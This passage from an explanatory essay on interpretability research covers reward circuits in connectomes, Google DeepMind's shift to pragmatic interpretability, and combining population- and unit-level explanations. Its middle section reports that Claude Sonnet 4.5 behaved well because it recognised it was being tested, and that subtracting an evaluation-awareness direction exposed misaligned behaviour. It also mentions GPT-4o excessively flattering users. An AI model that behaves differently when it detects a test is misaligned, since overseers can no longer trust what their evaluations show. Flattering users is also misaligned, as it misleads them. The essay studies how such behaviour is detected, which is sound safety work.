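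To use a connectome this way, biologists would have to work out what the reward circuits compute but not explain the whole brain, so the worm's record is weaker evidence against it. However, those circuits depend heavily on neuromodulators such as dopamine, whose effects a wiring diagram doesn't show. Marblestone and Payne plan to label the main neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help. Nobody has yet shown that a reward system copied from a mammal would make a language model behave better.

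### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now takes an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team starts from a practical safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and judges progress by a "proxy task", a test on current models that stands in for a problem it expects with future ones.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a suspiciously good rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best-performing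 direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

About seven weeks before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Potts wrote that he still couldn't point to a clear case of interpretability making AI safer. His example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI found had begun to flatter users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit. The Sonnet audit comes close to the kind of success Potts said was missing. It used the model's internals, but at the population level, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of how the model worked.

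The audit also shows how verification becomes the hard part. Subtracting a direction might bring out behaviour that the model had been hiding, or it might disturb the model and cause new bad behaviour. Either would raise the rate above zero. Google DeepMind's team calls telling the two apart a core difficulty of this work. One reasonable check would be to subtract other directions of the same size and see whether they raise the rate as much.

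The team's view of its own past work supports part of the argument from precedent. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders copied activations, and now thinks it would have learned more by testing them on real tasks. But it still recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, and describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". He also wants a mix of methods, since no single one can establish that a system is safe.

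### Working at both levels

Hu and colleagues think researchers should treat the level of explanation as something to discover. Someone who finds a unit that responds to only one thing should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it. In a study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for task features and could still read those features from the other neurons. Someone who finds a pattern across the population should check whether a few units or one circuit would be enough to produce the behaviour.

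Researchers explained the fly's compass by first using a theory and recordings of population activity, and then the connectome. In a language model, researchers could start with the Jacobian lens to find which parts of a computation to trace.

The order also affects how long the work takes. If a population-level method picked out five words of a 1,000-word answer where the model seemed to be doing something unexpected, tracing those five would take about 15 hours, instead of 3,000 for the whole answer. But anything the population-level method missed in the other words would go untraced, which may happen with behaviour that training has made automatic.
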